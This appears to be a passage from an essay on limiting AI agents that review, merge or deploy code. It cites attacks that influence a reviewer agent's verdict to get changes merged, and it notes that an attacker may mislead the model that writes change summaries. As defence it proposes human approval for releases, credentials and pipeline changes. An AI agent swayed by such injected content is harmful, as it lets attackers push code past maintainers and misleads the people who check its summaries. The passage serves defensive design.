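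This works because labelling requires little authority. An agent whose job is to merge code is harder to limit because it needs the power an attacker wants. Restricting its tools would not be enough, as GitInject's attacks on reviewers showed. If a reviewer's verdict is enough to merge a change, an attacker who can influence that verdict does not need any other tool.

Limits on an agent with broader authority have to apply to its decisions. A project could let the agent merge changes to documentation but require a person's approval for anything that affects releases, credentials or the pipeline itself. Similarly, a deployment agent could prepare an update but need a person's approval to release it.

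Sharma objects that people cannot defend by hand against automated attackers. The objection is fair when a maintainer has to approve every action, since busy people soon approve without looking. It is less persuasive when a maintainer approves only once before each release, as in npm's staged publishing. The person approving the release needs to examine the change itself rather than the agent's summary, because an attacker may have misled the model that wrote the summary.
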